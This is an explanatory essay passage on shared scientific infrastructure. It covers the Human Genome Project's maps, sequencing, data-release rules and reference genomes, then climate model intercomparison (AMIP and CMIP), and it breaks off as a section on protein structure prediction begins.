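A genetic map shows how often people inherit two traits or DNA markers together. When the body makes egg and sperm cells, matching chromosomes swap pieces, and the closer together two markers lie, the less often a swap separates them. Two markers are one centimorgan apart if a swap separates them about once in a hundred times. If nearly all family members with a disease share a marker, the gene responsible is probably near that marker, and researchers can learn this without knowing what the gene does. Cook-Deegan (1991), in *The Human Genome Project*, gives the example of Huntington's disease. Researchers found the approximate location of its gene in 1983 but had still not isolated it after seven years of intensive work.

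A physical map measures distance along the DNA itself. One useful kind is an ordered collection of clones, which are copies of DNA fragments that researchers grow in microbes and store in a freezer. Once researchers know how the fragments overlap, anyone who has traced a disease to a region can request that region's DNA.

The sequence is the most detailed physical map because it gives every letter. No machine can read a whole chromosome, so researchers read many short pieces and join those whose ends match. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle.

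### What the 1988 committee recommended

The US National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) set the order of work. It recommended starting on the maps at once, even with existing methods, and delaying large-scale sequencing until it was faster and cheaper. The longest continuous stretch that any single laboratory had sequenced by then was 150,000 letters, and the human genome is 20,000 times as long.

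Geneticists at the time were hunting for genes one by one, and each laboratory had to find its own clones. The committee expected a shared collection to pay for itself by ending this duplication. Even incomplete maps would be useful, and sequencing would later require the clones.

To improve the technology, the committee wanted a grant programme for projects that could increase the scale or efficiency of the work five to ten times. A project to study one interesting gene of 10,000 letters by standard methods would not qualify, but an attempt to sequence a million letters in a row might. The committee sketched three five-year periods with the same funding, in which the work would become five times as complex from one period to the next, and so 25 times as complex by the third as in the first. It advised against setting up one or a few large sequencing centres at that stage. Small laboratories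 had made nearly all the important advances in method, and if several medium-sized centres competed for the same goals, funders could later move money to the best.

Pilot projects would each sequence about a million continuous letters of DNA. The committee hoped they would reveal problems that smaller projects could not. For example, repeated stretches of DNA might let the pieces fit together in more than one way. For quality control, the committee suggested that a separate unit resequence a small sample of each group's work.

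The committee also wanted researchers to sequence simpler organisms in parallel, including yeast, a nematode worm and the fruit fly, whose genomes are between 0.5% and 3% the size of the human one. This would give researchers practice and help them interpret the human genome. Researchers can study what a gene does more easily in a fly than in a person, and a stretch of DNA that is nearly the same in mice and humans has probably survived because it does something important.

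The proposed budget was $200 million a year for 15 years, or roughly 3% of what the US government spent on biological research. National Academies Press' *Implementation and Management Strategies*, a chapter of the same report, divides the annual sum into $120 million for about 1,200 staff, $55 million for buildings and equipment, and $25 million, an eighth of the total, for the clone store, the data centre, quality control and an advisory board. The committee insisted that none of the money come out of existing biology grants, because the people who held those grants would use the results.

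### The objections

In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a professor at the University of Utah, started a letter-writing campaign to stop the Human Genome Project. Utz's *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea* reports that 55 people from 33 institutions wrote to the acting director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. All of them objected to the cost.

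Stavnezer (1990), a molecular geneticist at the University of Massachusetts, wrote that the same money would pay for a thousand ordinary research grants. She argued that about 95% of the genome was "junk as far as we can tell" and that students would not want to do such drudgery. Researchers had found the genes for cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy without detailed sequence, she pointed out, and a better genetic map would be more useful. In the opinion article *Yes*, Davis complained that the idea had come from an administrator at the Department of Energy who wanted to bring "big science" into biology, not from geneticists with a pressing need.

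The critics' argument about junk DNA has turned out to be their weakest. Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins, but researchers have since found that some of the rest controls when genes are active. The critics were right that much of the work was repetitive, though it attracted engineers, statisticians and computer scientists as well as technicians. Stavnezer later called the project "most important and wonderful". Jordan recalls in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* that most of the criticism stopped once laboratories began to release the sequences of simpler organisms, and that former critics started lobbying for their own favourite species to be sequenced next. Neither Jordan nor Utz is a neutral source on the critics, because Jordan helped to run the project at NIH and Utz's account appears on the website of the institute that grew out of it.

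The objection about cost was never properly tested, because nobody can know what researchers would have discovered with a thousand more grants. Stavnezer was right about the genetic map, which was the first part of the project to produce useful results.

### How the plan changed

The first genetic map of the whole human genome, published in 1987, had 403 markers called RFLPs (restriction fragment length polymorphisms). Certain enzymes cut DNA wherever they meet a particular short sequence. If a person has a different letter at one of these sites, the enzyme does not cut there and leaves one long fragment instead of two short ones. An RFLP usually has only two versions, so a parent often has the same version on both copies of a chromosome, and the marker then can't show which copy a child inherited.

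The project's goal was a map with markers one centimorgan apart. By 1991 people doubted that RFLPs would achieve this, according to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, a history by former NIH staff Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson. The genome centre at NIH started a stopgap project to make a coarser map, but a new type of marker, the microsatellite, soon overtook it. A microsatellite is a short sequence, such as CA, repeated many times in a row. The number of repeats varies so much that most parents carry two different versions. Laboratories could also detect microsatellites with a common method of copying DNA, which made it easy for one group to use another's markers.

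Most genetic mappers switched from RFLPs to microsatellites. In 1994 the French laboratory Généthon published a map of 2,066 microsatellites, and an international group then produced a map of 5,826 markers, spaced 0.7 centimorgans apart on average. A researcher looking for a gene now had a better than 99% chance of narrowing the search to less than 0.2% of the genome. NIH had met its goal, so it cut funding for genetic mapping and encouraged its grantees to move to physical mapping.

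NIH had prepared for changes like this. Some of its advisers had seen research centres in other fields keep their money long after they stopped being useful, so staff had to show a continuing need before renewing a mapping centre. Other advisers had warned against naming particular technologies in the five-year plan. The first plan was out of date within three years anyway. Genome grants normally lasted three years instead of the usual five, and many had numerical goals that let staff raise or cut funding partway through.

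Physical mapping was harder. Yeast could carry large pieces of human DNA, but it often lost parts of them or joined pieces from different parts of the genome. Maps were still scarce when sequencing began, so the stages overlapped more than the committee had imagined.

Sequencing also started early. In 1994 John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were leading work on the nematode worm, proposed to begin on human DNA two or three years before NIH had expected to fund it. NIH compromised by funding pilot projects. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reports that six US centres received $60 million over three years and expected to sequence about 3% of the genome in the first two years.

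Many of the problems the pilots uncovered were administrative. Laboratories counted finished letters differently and included different things in their costs, so Guyer and other staff introduced a standard progress report and a single definition of cost. In 1997 the centres exchanged raw data and tried to reconstruct each other's sequences. In a second round, they also resequenced the disputed places and found 120 single-letter discrepancies in 1.59 million letters, or one in 13,250, which was within the project's limit of one error in 10,000.

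In 1998 the centres adopted a common quality score called Phred, developed by Phil Green. If *P* is the estimated probability that a letter is wrong, the score is

*Q* = −10 log₁₀ *P*

so a chance of one in 10,000 gives a score of 40. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that was the other main funder, gave laboratories credit only for letters that met this standard and were already in a public database.

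The same year, a company called Celera Genomics announced that it would sequence the genome by 2001 and sell access to the result. It planned to skip the maps, break up all the DNA at random and use software to reassemble the pieces. The public centres compared the two approaches over a summer, then adopted a new plan to publish a rough draft by 2001 and the finished sequence by 2003. NIH concentrated its money on three large centres, a step the 1988 committee had thought premature.

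The public project and Celera both produced drafts. Celera's suggests that maps were no longer essential for a draft by the late 1990s, although the company also used the public project's data. This weakens the case that maps had to come before sequence. The early maps were still worth making, because geneticists had been using them to find disease genes for years.

### Releasing the data every day

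In February 1996 the project's funders and leading scientists met in Bermuda to agree on rules for sharing. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, they agreed that all human sequence from large publicly funded centres should be free and in the public domain. They also agreed that centres should release partly assembled stretches as soon as possible, in some cases automatically every day, and submit finished sequence to public databases immediately. By contrast, biologists normally kept their data until they had published a paper.

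*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of sequence data to researchers who studied the nematode worm. They had shared unfinished work to catch errors and avoid working on the same stretch of DNA twice. In the human project, the rules also made it harder to patent genes. Agreement in principle was not enough. NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so they could insist on the rules, while Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own policies to stay in the project.

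### Cost and accuracy

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project, announced in April 2003 that the project had finished more than two years early. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) puts the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a forecast of $3 billion. The annual figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* total about $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, unadjusted for inflation. Annual spending did not pass $200 million until 1995. Only a small part of the money went to sequencing human DNA. The rest paid for work on other organisms, new technology, computing, studies of disease and research on ethics.

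The finished sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain most genes. It had 341 gaps, compared with almost 150,000 in the draft. Checks found about one error in 100,000 letters, a tenth of the rate the standard allowed. The project left out some long, highly repetitive regions that nobody could yet sequence reliably.

### Guessing at genes and searching the whole genome

The value of these shared resources is clearest in the search for the causes of common diseases. In a candidate-gene study, researchers start with a hypothesis about a particular gene. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, for example, so researchers asked whether people with depression were more likely to carry a particular version of the gene for the protein that transports it. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands or millions of places in the genome,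 without first choosing a gene to test. Researchers could not do this until they had the reference sequence, a catalogue of common variants and cheap chips for detecting them.

Few candidate-gene findings held up. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002) examined 166 associations that had been studied at least three times and found that only six had replicated consistently. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, and few groups agreed with each other. Even combining many studies did not settle whether a gene was linked to depression. The table gives five pooled analyses of the same variant of the serotonin transporter gene. An odds ratio of 1.09 means that the variant is associated with 9% higher odds of depression, and power is the chance that a study of that size would detect the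 effect.

| Studies pooled | People with depression | Comparison group | Odds ratio | p-value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 275 | 739 | 1.20 | 0.049 | 17% |
| 11 | 941 | 2,110 | 1.08 | 0.198 | 12% |
| 14 | 1,961 | 3,402 | 1.05 | 0.28 | 11% |
| 22 | 3,752 | 5,707 | 1.11 | below 0.05 | 52% |
| 39 | 6,836 | 14,903 | 1.09 | 0.007 | 66% |

Three of the five analyses found a link at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and two did not. The largest included an average of only 175 people with depression per study. Richard Border and colleagues later tested 18 popular candidate genes for depression in samples of roughly 62,000 to 443,000 people. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* recounts that they found little evidence for any of them.

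Simple arithmetic shows how a whole literature can go wrong like this. Suppose researchers test 1,000 guesses, of which ten are right, and each study has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. They will find two of the ten, but they will also get about 50 false positives, because 5% of the 990 wrong guesses will pass the usual significance test by luck. Only about one in 26 positive results will be true.

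Genome-wide studies use a much stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%. Testing about a million independent places in the genome at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers divide 0.05 by a million and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Reaching that threshold usually takes thousands of participants, often far more.

Genome-wide results have been much more reliable. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* reports 155 successes in 181 attempts to replicate genome-wide findings among Europeans, when chance alone would have produced about nine. But *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* reports that only 40% of earlier findings reached the strict threshold again, a much harder test than ordinary replication. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of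 the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, examined studies of measurable traits. Most did not report enough data to judge, and findings from the rest replicated less often than expected, partly because researchers had overstated the size of their follow-up samples.

Searching without a hypothesis deserves only part of the credit for all of this. Larger samples and stricter thresholds would also have prevented most of the false candidate-gene findings, but they would not have helped researchers guess the right genes. *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* concludes that researchers had typically picked the wrong variants and expected effects that were too large. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, describes the risk of depression as spread across many places in the genome, each with a very small effect. Biologists knew too little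 about depression to guess where to look, and the shared data let them search without that knowledge.

### Medical promises

Project researchers compared their achievement to the Apollo moon landing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*. The 1988 committee had expected detailed maps to bring major health benefits quickly. The maps did help researchers find genes. NHGRI counted fewer than 100 known disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 in 2003, and these discoveries made it possible to diagnose many rare disorders with a DNA test.

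Treatments took much longer. Researchers who knew the cause of a disease still had to work out how to deliver a remedy to the right cells. They isolated the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, but the first drug to act on the faulty protein arrived in 2012, and a combination that helps most patients followed in 2019. They found the Huntington's gene in 1993, and thirty years later doctors still had no approved drug that slowed the disease. Biochemists identified the exact fault behind sickle cell anaemia in the 1950s, and regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for it in 2023.

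The committee also hoped for new ways to diagnose manic-depressive illness, now called bipolar disorder, but psychiatrists still diagnose it from symptoms. In 2003 NHGRI called for tools to find the inherited contributions to common diseases and for a way to sequence a person's genome for under $1,000. Genome-wide studies largely met the first goal, although most of the variants they find are poor predictors of any one person's disease risk. The second goal took more than a decade to reach.

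### An old reference that is hard to replace

About 70% of the reference genome comes from one man. Late in the pilot stage, NIH staff discovered that the people whose DNA the centres were using had not given proper consent. Staff had to recruit new donors and commission new clone collections, and the centres came to rely heavily on one of the new collections. This mattered little for the first goal, which was to have any human sequence at all.

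The contents of the reference genome matter more now that laboratories use it to read other people's DNA. A typical sequencing machine reads DNA in millions of short pieces, and software places each piece where it best matches the reference. If a patient's DNA differs a lot from the reference at some point, the software may misplace the piece or discard it. If the patient has a stretch that the reference lacks, pieces from that stretch have no correct place to go. These errors, called reference bias, are hard to notice because the laboratory sees only the differences in pieces that the software placed.

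In 2022 the international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome, except for the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023. The sequence added nearly 200 million letters to the standard reference. It reduced false differences in a set of 269 medically important genes up to twelvefold, but it still represented a single genome.

A pangenome combines many people's genomes, usually in a network that has a single path where the genomes match and branches where they differ. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium released a first draft in 2023, built from 47 people, and a second release in 2025 with more than 200. Compared with standard methods, using the first draft cut errors in detecting small variants by 34% and roughly doubled the number of large variants researchers could detect.

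Laboratories have been slow to make much smaller changes than this. The 2013 version of the standard reference, GRCh38, corrected many errors in the 2009 version, but a survey of clinical laboratories published in 2021 found that only a small minority had switched. Most of the others thought the benefits too small to justify the time and money.

Their reluctance is understandable, because geneticists identify a variant by its position in the reference, and the positions change with each version. A laboratory that switches has to convert its old records, check that its databases and software use the same version, and validate its tests again. Some variants do not convert cleanly. For laboratories that test a few well-studied genes, the new version may hardly change any results, so each one can reasonably wait, even if patients as a whole would benefit from a general move. This lock-in also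 affects the people who maintain the standard. The Genome Reference Consortium, which is responsible for GRCh38, indefinitely postponed its next version with new positions.

A pangenome is even harder to adopt because it is a branching network, which has no single line of positions and needs different software. Its builders therefore included the old reference as one of the paths. A laboratory can use the pangenome to place its pieces of DNA, then report the results in the positions everyone already uses. This gives the laboratory much of the improvement in accuracy without converting its old records.

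## Climate models run on a common experiment

Climate scientists cannot check a simulation of the climate in 2100 against a known answer, the way speech researchers could check a transcript against the words the speaker had read, or genome centres could settle a disputed letter by sequencing it again. Dozens of models simulate that climate, and their results differ. Since the 1980s, climate scientists have studied these differences through model intercomparison, which means running many models under identical prescribed conditions and comparing the output. These comparisons usually produce no winner or overall score.

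A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere, and usually the ocean, into a grid of cells and calculates step by step how air, water and heat move between them. Its main equations come from physics that long predates computers, but the grid is too coarse for some important processes. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) puts the resolution of recent models at around a quarter of a degree, which is nearly 30 kilometres at the equator. Most clouds are smaller than that. Modellers therefore use parameterizations, simplified formulas that estimate the effect of clouds and other small-scale processes from the average conditions in a cell. Observations leave many of the numbers in these formulas uncertain, so each modelling group adjusts them until its model as a whole behaves realistically.

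### From radiation codes to clouds

Every climate model includes code that calculates how heat radiation passes through the air. An international project began comparing these radiation codes in 1982. For cloudless skies, the simplest case, the codes differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre, according to Durack, Taylor and colleagues in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre. A code can have a large error in the total and still be roughly right about a change, but nobody could assume that.

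The comparison showed that some of the codes were wrong without showing which ones. Regnault had met the same limit when he compared thermometers. The comparison preceded better instruments and created the demand for them. The project led to a recommendation that modellers check their codes against observations, and a follow-up project set out to collect the measurements. The US Department of Energy then reused much of the follow-up project's design for a programme of atmospheric radiation measurements that began in 1989.

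The Department of Energy also started FANGIO, which compared whole atmospheric models in the late 1980s. Its purpose was to find out why models disagreed about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The organisers prescribed the same change in sea surface temperature for every model, rather than waiting for a simulated ocean to warm up, and looked at how each simulated atmosphere responded. The 19 model versions differed mainly in how their clouds changed. Low clouds cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, so a model warms more if they thin out as it warms, and less if they thicken.

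FANGIO directed modellers' attention to clouds, but it could not show how real clouds behave. More than thirty years later, *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, by Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, still names clouds as the main source of disagreement about climate sensitivity.

### Ten years of weather for every model

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1990. Its organisers asked every group to simulate the same decade, 1979 to 1988, using the observed changes in sea surface temperature and sea ice. They also set standard values for the strength of sunlight (1,365 watts per square metre) and the concentration of carbon dioxide (345 parts per million). Because every model had the same ocean surface, differences between their results had to come from how they represented the atmosphere and the land.

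Each group chose everything inside its own model, including the grid, the land surface and the formulas for clouds and rain. Groups submitted three-dimensional monthly averages for all 120 months in a standard format. FANGIO had asked only for global and latitude-band averages from a simulated perpetual July. The richer AMIP data allowed 26 teams of analysts to each study a different aspect of the models.

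These simulations required a lot of computing. The Department of Energy provided the computers through a new programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which gave many groups their first chance to run their model for more than one simulated year. The computer time probably helped attract participants. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020) report in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* that 31 groups, nearly the whole field, had taken part by 1995.

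AMIP's official aims were to compare the models with each other and with observations, and to explain the differences. The organisers hoped the explanations would help modellers fix their errors, especially in how they treated rainfall and rising warm air. But AMIP provided no direct evidence about future warming, because it took sea temperatures as given.

### CMIP and the opening of the data

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) extended the idea to models in which the ocean and atmosphere affect each other. Its organisers planned it under the World Climate Research Programme after a 1994 workshop, and the first phase started in 1996. Each later phase has supplied results for a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The organisers skipped CMIP4 so that the phase numbers would match those of the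 IPCC's reports.

| Phase | Main IPCC report | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 and CMIP2 | Third (2001) | Simulated oceans; carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year |
| CMIP3 | Fourth (2007) | Simulations of the twentieth century, several emissions scenarios, open data |
| CMIP5 | Fifth (2013–14) | More experiments, many of them for users outside climate modelling |
| CMIP6 | Sixth (2021–23) | 22 specialised projects around a small required core |
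| CMIP7 | Seventh (in preparation) | A short optional list of priority experiments; more use of models that calculate carbon dioxide levels from emissions |

Coupled models improved over this period. Many models in the first two phases needed flux adjustment, an artificial correction to the exchange between ocean and atmosphere, but by the third phase most did not. Nobody can say how much the comparisons contributed, since computers and observations were also improving.

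In the first two phases, the organisers could store little output, and only a few modelling groups had access to it. An attempt to collect more produced just 12 complete sets because preparing them took a lot of extra work. CMIP3 opened all its data, more than 30 terabytes, to any student or researcher. The programme at Livermore hosted the collection, and a network of data centres in several countries later took on the storage. Shared names, units and file formats were as important as free access because they let an analyst run one program on the output of every model.

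Before this, the people who analysed a model's results had usually helped to build it, but afterwards a specialist in monsoons or crop yields could compare twenty models without running any of them. *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) reports that the paper describing the sixth phase had more than 10,000 citations by August 2025. Governments and companies also use the data to assess climate risks.

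### What a collection of models can tell you

Many of these users treat the spread of the models' results as a measure of how uncertain the future is. For example, one set of fifth-phase models projects that India will warm by about 4.0 ± 1.3°C by the end of the century if emissions are very high. The models came from whichever groups volunteered and weren't chosen to cover the range of possibilities, so the ±1.3°C isn't a true margin of error. Some scientists regard the spread as only a lower bound on the uncertainty, and nobody knows how much larger the true uncertainty is.

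Observed climate trends can fall outside the range of model results. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern part has cooled slightly, but the average model shows the opposite pattern. Dunne and colleagues report that the observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean are at or beyond the edge of the range that sixth-phase models produce.

Averaging can also hide results the models agree on. Many models predict that warming will dry out large areas of the subtropics, but they place the drying at slightly different latitudes. When researchers average the models' maps, one model's drying cancels another's increase in rain, and the average shows much less drying than any single model does.

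#### Related models

Modellers copy code from each other, which saves years of work but means that a model with a new name can be largely an old one. Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) reports that the final version of their study identifies 12 main families. Models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important properties. Three families supplied about 70% of the model versions in CMIP's sixth phase, up from about half in the third. Two of the three grew large partly because other centres could easily get the code, which is public in one case and widely licensed in Europe in the other.

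This can distort an average. Suppose four teams independently write models that give climate sensitivities of 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 5.0°C. The average is 3.5°C. The fourth team then publishes its code, and two other groups use it to build models that give 4.9 and 5.1°C. The average of the six is now 4.0°C, and half of them agree on about 5°C, although nobody has learned anything new about the climate. Counting the three related models as one, with their average of 5.0°C, brings the overall average back to 3.5°C.

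Errors that models share do not cancel out when you average them. Suppose there are *n* models whose errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

A set of 24 models is equivalent to 24 independent estimates if ρ is zero, but to only about eight if ρ is 0.09. Kuma and colleagues cite a 2011 study that used a different method and also found that 24 models from the third phase were equivalent to about eight.

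When Kuma and colleagues weighted models by ancestry, the difference in average climate sensitivity between the fifth and sixth phases shrank from 0.47 to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent rise may therefore have come from which model families had the most members. The same weighting widened the gap in the energy imbalance caused by doubling carbon dioxide, so ancestry does not explain all the differences between the phases. Ancestry is also an imperfect guide to how much a model should count. Groups may copy code because it is good, and giving its descendants less weight then discards information.

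#### Models that ran hot

Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article by climate researchers, reports another problem with the sixth phase. About a fifth of the models had sensitivities outside the range that other evidence made very likely, and 18% had sensitivities above 5°C. A 2020 review had combined historical observations, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and put the 90% range at 2.2 to 4.9°C. The most sensitive models also tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble reproducing it too.

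Earlier IPCC reports had mostly weighted every model equally, a practice critics called model democracy. This had worked reasonably well, largely because the models' climate sensitivities happened to cover about the same range as the other evidence. For its sixth report, the IPCC instead averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched past warming. It then combined this average with results from an emulator, a much simpler model set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity from all the evidence. The combined estimates of warming by 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the unweighted average of the models, depending on the scenario.

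Counting by family keeps related models from being counted more than once, but it takes outside evidence to show that a whole family is wrong. In the invented example, the models that gave about 5°C might also have simulated far more warming over the twentieth century than was observed. Giving them less weight for that reason would bring the estimate below 3.5°C, towards the 3.0°C average of the other three families.

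Past temperatures are also an imperfect check. Modellers adjust their parameterizations partly to match observations, so a good match may come from errors that cancel out. For example, Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe how modellers can correct a model's global energy balance by changing how fast its ice crystals fall. They also found that most studies comparing CMIP models with "observations" use reanalyses, which fill the gaps between measurements with the help of a weather model. If the weather model and the climate model have the same fault, their results will match even though both are wrong. This is a good reason to use several kinds of evidence, as the IPCC did.

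The IPCC published its adjusted results only for global temperature and sea level, so anyone studying rainfall in one region still has to use the original models. The Carbon Brief article suggests leaving out models whose short-term response to carbon dioxide falls outside the IPCC's likely range, about 40% of the total. Researchers can also compare all the models at the same amount of global warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each one reaches it. The article suggests still using the hot models to study unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

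### The long life of RCP8.5

Every model needs the same assumptions about emissions to project the future. The fifth phase used scenarios called representative concentration pathways, which date from 2011. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that the atmosphere would trap by 2100. The sixth phase replaced it with a similar scenario, SSP5-8.5.

A scenario with very high emissions is useful even if it is unlikely, because a large change in emissions makes the climate's response easier to tell apart from natural variation and shows what severe warming would look like. But many people came to treat RCP8.5 as a forecast. Even Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, who criticize how people use CMIP, call RCP8.5 "the business as usual scenario".

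By 2017, critics were questioning whether the scenario was plausible, but the sixth phase still included its successor. The process was also slow. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took from 2015 to 2020 to go from the first work on that phase's scenarios to the last climate model runs. By then, the first five years of the projected period had already passed, and studies of climate impacts could start only later.

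Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the seventh phase, write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policies and recent trends in emissions. Some of these changes came after 2011, so RCP8.5 was not necessarily a poor choice at the time. Its history still shows how long a shared assumption can stay in use after people begin to doubt it.

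The new High scenario has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, but they are meant to be as high as is plausible. In it, governments abandon climate policies, countries cooperate less, and renewable energy gets cheaper more slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that this is not business as usual. A separate Medium scenario continues the policies in force in 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the whole set of scenarios to give between about 1.5 and almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with the late nineteenth century. They acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgement and do not attach probabilities to the scenarios.

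They did not try to match the new scenarios to the old ones. Matching would have made it easier to compare the new models with earlier ones, which is the usual argument for keeping an outdated standard. But CMIP already has idealised experiments for that purpose, such as an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide. These do not go out of date, because they are not forecasts. Keeping some tests fixed for comparison while revising others is a practical way to limit lock-in.

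### How CMIP shaped climate research

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that we can't understand why a science developed as it did without looking at its technological infrastructure, which for him includes working relationships between scientists as well as shared machines. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues apply this idea to CMIP and argue that the project has changed the questions climate scientists ask and the tools they use.

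The historian Paul Edwards viewed this influence favourably in 2010, writing that the comparisons had turned climate modelling from "a craft activity of individual laboratories" into a standardised, collective one and had joined isolated groups into a network. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues agree that CMIP made research more efficient, because a laboratory no longer has to design its own experiment, assemble the input data and invent a file format. But they doubt that it made research better at explaining the climate.

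They also complain that CMIP drew effort towards the largest and most detailed models. Each phase was an international event, and every major centre wanted its newest model ready for it, while simpler models got less attention. Ecologists and economists, by contrast, use models of many sizes. A simple model leaves out a lot, but a researcher can see why it produces its results. The IPCC later used an emulator to correct the average of the large models, which supports this complaint. However, CMIP's sixth phase did include a comparison of simple models.

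They also complain that analysts treat the models as black boxes. They examined 280 papers that used fifth-phase results and appeared in six leading journals between 2012 and 2018. Of these, 125 explored future climate change, 86 compared models with observations and 98 tried to interpret the models' results, with some papers counted more than once. None of the 98 looked in detail at the parameterizations. A typical paper might find that models with more warming in one part of the ocean also have more rain in another, but not trace the link back to the formulas that produce it. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues conclude that CMIP results almost never guide improvements to the models, although this was one of AMIP's main aims.

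The count overstates the problem because it leaves out papers that analyse only one or two models, where researchers are most likely to examine the formulas. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues acknowledge that many such studies exist. They also have no comparable count from before CMIP, so opening the data may have added thousands of papers by outsiders without reducing the number written by people who know the models well.

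Other evidence supports a milder version of the complaint. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a July 2026 review by Brown, Bischof and colleagues, finds that later generations of models have reduced many errors but many others have persisted for decades. For example, models still make the sea too warm in the southeast Pacific and too cold in the North Atlantic. These errors may persist because clouds and ocean mixing are hard to represent, rather than because modellers ignore the comparisons. Either way, seeing the same error in every phase has not been enough to remove it. Removing it takes people who know each model's code and have time to find the cause.

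### The burden on modelling centres

CMIP takes up a lot of that time. The fifth phase used so much computing and staff time that it held up other research at modelling centres. The organisers wanted the sixth to be less tied to the IPCC's schedule, so they moved the emissions scenarios from the required core to a voluntary project. Most groups ran the scenarios anyway, and the results became by far the most used projections of that phase.

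The sixth phase also let groups of scientists propose specialised comparisons, on subjects such as clouds or the carbon cycle, and the organisers endorsed 22 of them. Each comparison came with its own requests for simulations and data. Dunne and colleagues write that modelling centres came to see these requests as one enormous demand, and that many were eager to finish everything in time for the IPCC's sixth report. CMIP's leaders later consulted the centres and concluded that continuing this way was "unsustainable".

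For its seventh phase, CMIP cut the wider list of requests but slightly expanded the required core. The core now includes the simulation of the period since 1850, which had been a separate requirement, and three short experiments that measure how strongly carbon dioxide and other human influences change a model's energy balance. It still includes the AMIP experiment, which now runs from 1979 to 2021. CMIP has stopped endorsing whole projects and has instead picked individual experiments from them for an optional list, the Assessment Fast Track, which covers what the IPCC is most likely to need. The specialised projects can continue on their own schedules.

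This reduces the work but doesn't change the incentives. Dunne and colleagues point out that modelling centres bear most of the cost of the simulations, while much of the credit goes to the people who publish analyses of them. Hewitt and colleagues propose separating CMIP's two current functions. Research projects would continue as before, and a service with steady funding would update the simulations of the recent past every year and the projections every five years. According to Dunne and colleagues, no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the capacity to run such a service.

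## Protein structure prediction and its blind test

Climate scientists can't check a projection for 2100 until that year, but scientists who predict the shapes of proteins usually wait only a few months for other laboratories to work out the true shapes by experiment. Since 1994, the field has used this delay to run a blind test, in which none of the competitors know the answers. Scores on difficult proteins stayed low for more than twenty years. Between 2016 and 2020, programs became about as accurate as experiments for many proteins.

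### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 main kinds. Genes specify the order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An antibody, for example, works because part of it fits part of a virus.

Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a small protein with chemicals and found that it recovered its shape once he removed them. This suggested that a protein's amino acid sequence alone determines its shape, so a good enough program should be able to calculate the shape from the sequence. The difficulty is the number of possible shapes, which would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, for a chain of 100 amino acids if each could take just three positions relative to the one before.

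Laboratories can find the shape without this calculation, for instance by firing X-rays through a crystal of the protein or by freezing many copies and photographing them with an electron microscope. This can take months or years for a single protein, whereas sequences became cheap to obtain.

### An archive and a contest

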